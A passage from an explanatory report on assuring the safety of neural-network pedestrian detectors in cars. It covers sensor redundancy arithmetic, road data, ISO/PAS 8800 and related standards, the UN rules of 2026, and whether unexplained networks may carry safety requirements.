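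A second sensor can break this pattern, depending on how the car combines the two. SMIRK brakes only if both the radar and the camera network respond, which protects against needless braking but makes missed pedestrians more likely. If the radar misses 1% of pedestrians and the camera network 1.3%, independently of each other, SMIRK misses about 2.3%.

A car that brakes when either of two sensors detects a pedestrian misses only the pedestrians that both sensors miss. Suppose the invented detector works alongside another sensor that also misses 1.3% of pedestrians in the test. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in about 1 in 6,000 cases. If the other sensor is a second camera network that depends on shadows in the same way, the rate is 1 in 310, even if the two networks' errors are otherwise unrelated. On the road, where 30% of pedestrians lack a shadow, the two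 camera networks together would miss 4.8% of pedestrians.

A radar does not use shadows, so in this respect it complements a camera better than a second camera would. The carmaker still has to measure how often the radar and camera fail together, because conditions such as heavy rain might affect both. The SMIRK tests offer little evidence on this, because all the pedestrians had the same simulated radar signature and all the geometric shapes shared a simpler one.

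Braking whenever either sensor responds also adds up their false alarms, which SMIRK's developers considered the harder hazard for a driver to control.

### Evidence from the road

Unlike test sets that engineers assemble, driving data from ordinary use contain situations in their true proportions, including those that nobody has thought to name. If 30% of pedestrians have no shadow, about 30% of those in a fair sample of recordings will have none. Carmakers can collect such data safely by running a new network in shadow mode, in which it processes the camera images but does not control the car. *CUBICS* uses shadow mode to gather statistical evidence for individual components. It also notes that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is usually not available in industry today, so safety cases combine numbers for some components with qualitative reasoning for the rest.

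A carmaker needs about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss to show at 95% confidence that a car misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 pedestrians in its path. The result would cover only the places and seasons in which the cars drove. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network trained before electric scooters arrived, which would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians.

Missed pedestrians are also hard to count, because a network produces no detection when it misses someone. The carmaker needs another source to reveal the miss, such as a lidar, the driver's braking, or a later image in which the network does find the pedestrian. If that source has the same weakness, the miss goes uncounted. For example, if two camera networks both need shadows to detect pedestrians, checking the first against the second would undercount the first network's misses.

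Each time a carmaker retrains a network, it has to work out how much of the old evidence still applies. Given the findings of D'Amour and colleagues, it can't assume that the new version will fail in the same places as the old one. It can store the recorded encounters and run each new version on them before release, which is much faster than repeating the driving. But engineers will want to train the new network on the encounters that the old one got wrong, and any recording they use for training can no longer serve as a test.

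## What the standards ask of learned perception

SMIRK's developers took their 93% limit from an example in a guidance document. A carmaker would rather take such limits, and the methods for checking them, from a standard that competitors and regulators also accept. The main document of this kind for neural networks is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published on 13 December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready. Simon Burton led the project, according to a University of York profile, in which he says that engineers still need better methods of specifying and evaluating safety criteria.

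The ISO specification covers electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It deals with random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies of AI elements. In a pedestrian detector, a flipped memory bit would be a random hardware error, and a bug in the program that resizes the camera images would be a systematic error. A missed pedestrian in an otherwise faultless system would be an output insufficiency. The specification focuses on machine learning but explicitly leaves out the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

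### How it extends the older standards

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Camera-based perception falls under all three standards because it uses complex sensors to interpret the vehicle's surroundings. ISO 21448 does not apply to some other AI components, such as ISO's example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, because they do not have to interpret their surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) likewise uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for an AI component that estimates how much charge a battery holds, and adds that a system with complex sensors would also need ISO 21448.

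Engineers first have to decide which parts of ISO 26262 still make sense for a trained network. One annex of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the gaps in ISO 26262 when it is applied to machine learning, and another discusses what counts as a software unit inside a neural network. Swedish practitioners had raised similar questions in workshops held by Borg and colleagues.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard therefore assumes someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. According to the framework, the older standards do not provide this conversion for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over.

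That conversion is difficult, and the features a network relies on can make it harder. Suppose a car is allowed to overlook at most one pedestrian in a million, its network receives ten images of each pedestrian, and one detection is enough to make the car brake. If misses in successive images are independent, the network can miss pedestrians in 25% of images, since 0.25¹⁰ is about one in a million. If it instead misses certain people in every image because they lack a cue it relies on, its miss rate per image can be no higher than one in a million. The same requirement for the vehicle can therefore lead to limits on the network that differ by a factor of 250,000, depending on how long errors persist.

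### From the safety argument to operation

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes an iterative life cycle for the AI component. Engineers first construct the assurance argument and define safety requirements for the AI system, then manage the data and develop the model. They derive the requirements from sources that include the safety requirements for the surrounding system, a definition of the possible inputs, and insufficiencies found during operation. Because the argument comes first, it serves as a plan for collecting evidence, and the team can revise it as results come in.

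The clauses of the specification give a team several chances to notice a counterintuitive feature. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented detector that misses pedestrians without shadows:

| Clause of ISO/PAS 8800 | Subject | How a dependence on shadows might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Safety requirements | The definition of inputs includes overcast days |
| 11 | Data | An analysis shows that nearly all pedestrians in the dataset have shadows |
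| 12 | Verification and validation | Tests on overcast days produce more misses |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Engineers trace these misses to the lack of shadows |
| 14 | Operation | Cars in use record misses under cloud |

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 is the most promising clause. It gives datasets their own life cycle, with safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. As part of the safety analysis, the team could list everything that stays the same in the training images before training begins. The other stages would reveal a problem with cloudy weather only if somebody thought of such weather or the detector missed people. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), a worked example from the British standards body, follows an object detector through the life cycle but does not address every requirement.

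*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) proposed that ISO/PAS 8800 and similar standards refer to a causal model of how machine learning systems become unsafe. The published ISO/PAS 8800 contains a causal model of the sources of functional insufficiencies and uses it to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. Like the chain in ISO 21448, such a model directs attention from a wrong output to its cause.

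Abrecht and colleagues say that their approach of listing safety concerns inspired ISO/PAS 8800, but they do not say which parts. Some headings in the draft that ISO issued in August 2024 resemble entries on their list. Both documents cover distributional shift and the quantification of uncertainty, and the draft's heading "Alignment of intention" is similar to their concern about mismatches between what engineers intend, specify and implement. These are common topics in machine learning, so the resemblance only suggests influence. The draft has no separate heading for incomprehensibility, the concern that includes counterintuitive features.

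### Evidence without knowledge of the features

The draft does have headings on verifying feature selection, on attention or saliency maps (heatmaps like those used to find the horse classifier's source tag), and on interpretable latent features, which are internal values that a person can make sense of. These are all in Annex G, which is informative. In ISO's usage, that means it gives explanations and examples but imposes no requirements. The published edition also has an Annex G with the same title and status. The main clauses of that edition have headings for data, testing, safety analysis and operation, but none for explanation.

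ISO therefore appears to accept a safety argument without an account of the features a network uses. ISO's general reason, given in the introduction, is that AI has too many applications and the technology changes too fast for detailed process or product requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification instead sets out principles for an assurance argument that each project has to construct.

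This is a good reason not to prescribe heatmaps or sparse autoencoders, which may be obsolete in a few years, but it does not show that a team can argue convincingly without knowing the features. Two carmakers could follow the same clauses, one with intervention tests on every suspicious cue and the other with a single average score, and an assessor would have to judge whether either argument was good enough. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* argued in 2022 that safety experts had described how to structure such arguments without defining the evidence they needed. ISO has since included sections on categories of evidence and on the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, but it leaves the final judgement to the project.

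An example argument in the draft makes that judgement stricter by using assurance claim points. These are places in the argument where the team must justify its confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. For a pedestrian detector, a team could attach one to the assumption that the test images represent conditions on the road. An assessor could then ask for proof that the detector still works when pedestrians have no shadows or wear reflective strips.

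### Rules for the whole vehicle

Other standards and regulations cover the automated vehicle as a whole and treat its networks as parts of it. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists it as a 2025 technical specification. In the 2023 draft, its focus was level 3 vehicles and level 4 vehicles, which drive without human backup within their operational design domain. The specification starts from overall safety goals and also considers cybersecurity. For learned components, its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so a carmaker that follows both would probably have to answer much the same question about features twice.

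UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, puts more weight on what happens after a car goes on sale. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that the standard attaches safety performance indicators to parts of the assurance case. These are measurements that show whether a claim still holds. If the safety case claimed that the invented detector missed at most 2% of pedestrians, the indicator would be its measured miss rate, which would rise to 12.4% where 30% of pedestrians lacked shadows. A few hundred pedestrians would be enough to refute the claim if another sensor revealed the misses. Engineers would then know to look for a cause, though the indicator would not reveal it.

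The UN rules for fully autonomous vehicles are the newest and will have legal force in many countries. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the forum voted twice on identical rules because two agreements govern such regulations. Countries in the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after adoption.

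Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The evidence comes from simulations, track tests and trials on real roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting performance once the cars are in use. None of the obligations in these reports concerns a network's internal workings. Like the American braking rule FMVSS 127, the UN rules cover the vehicle's behavior, but they require audits and continuing supervision as well as tests.

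Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data and keep it available for oversight, which could help to explain failures. If the recordings cover every step from the camera image to the brake command, an investigator could find where a failure like the one with the mannequin in reflective strips occurred. With only speed and braking data, the investigator would know little more than Kidd and Spivey did.

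### Should an unexplained network carry a safety requirement alone?

These documents allow different kinds of evidence, so people can still disagree about whether explanation should be compulsory. A strict rule would forbid any network from carrying a safety requirement alone unless engineers can explain which features it uses. Abrecht and colleagues provide the best grounds for this rule, although they do not propose it. They write that a safety argument has to identify the sources of errors, and that safety standards require engineers to understand a function's insufficiencies. They also think correcting wrong outputs is not enough, because the same wrong output can have several causes, each with its own remedy.

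The case for the strict rule is strongest when failures must be very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, a carmaker would need 300 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years, and engineers would have retrained the network many times by then. No one can test ordinary software for that long either, but its engineers can read the code and reason about what it will do in untested situations. Engineers who do not know a network's features cannot reason about it in the same way, so test results are the only evidence in the safety case.

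*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* comes closest to the opposite view, that measured performance and monitoring are enough. It describes its statistical methods as largely applicable to any component technology, but calls for extra care with problems such as overfitting in machine learning. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* also bases the safety argument on statistics about the remaining failures, but calls for a structured analysis of their causes as well.

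The main argument for this view is that an explanation does not give a failure rate, whereas a test on a representative sample of driving conditions counts misses whether or not the cues that caused them are known. Abrecht and colleagues concede that unknown influences leave some risk in any automated driving system, whether or not it uses a neural network. Explanations can also mislead, as Gagvani and colleagues found with the units inside their planner, so a rule that required explanations now might mainly produce convincing but misleading pictures.

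A driving examiner sees much as a learner does, and can guess which situations the learner will find hard. An examiner can't guess this way about a network, which weakens an argument that supporters of measurement could make, that no examiner asks learners how they recognise pedestrians. Engineers also have to measure the network's failure rate again after each change of camera, region or training data.

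Using two detectors can reduce the testing required. Suppose again that a car may miss one pedestrian in a million. Testing a single network for this would take three million independent pedestrians without a miss. If the car brakes when either of two detectors finds a pedestrian, and the two fail independently, each may miss one in a thousand, which the team can show with 3,000 pedestrians. Proving the independence by counting joint misses would take three million again, so the team needs less testing only if it has another reason to believe the detectors fail independently.

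Physics provides part of that reason for a camera and a radar, but for two camera networks the reason would have to concern their features, which may be the same in both, as in the four depth networks. The strict rule would therefore achieve little if carmakers just added a second unexplained camera network.

It seems more sensible to require explanations for particular claims than for every network. A team that claims two networks fail independently, or that old results apply to a new vehicle, should have to show which cues its networks use and confirm this with intervention tests. For a single, fixed network with a modest failure target, a fair sample from its operational design domain and continued monitoring may be enough. For a very rare failure that no other system could prevent, the strict rule seems right, because neither testing nor reasoning can then support the claim.

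### The next version of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. In March, ISO abandoned a proposal to replace the specification with a new one in several parts, including *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October 2026, it instead registered two projects for a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements and the life cycle for every kind of AI. Later parts are to add detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning.

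A requirement to test which features a network uses would fit best in a part on machine learning, because the general part has to apply to any AI technology. Before then, a separate technical report may show what good evidence looks like. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) lists the report as a project that began in June 2026 in ISO's working group on safety and AI. A worked example of a detector that passes a test of average performance but fails when shadows disappear would give assessors something concrete to ask for.
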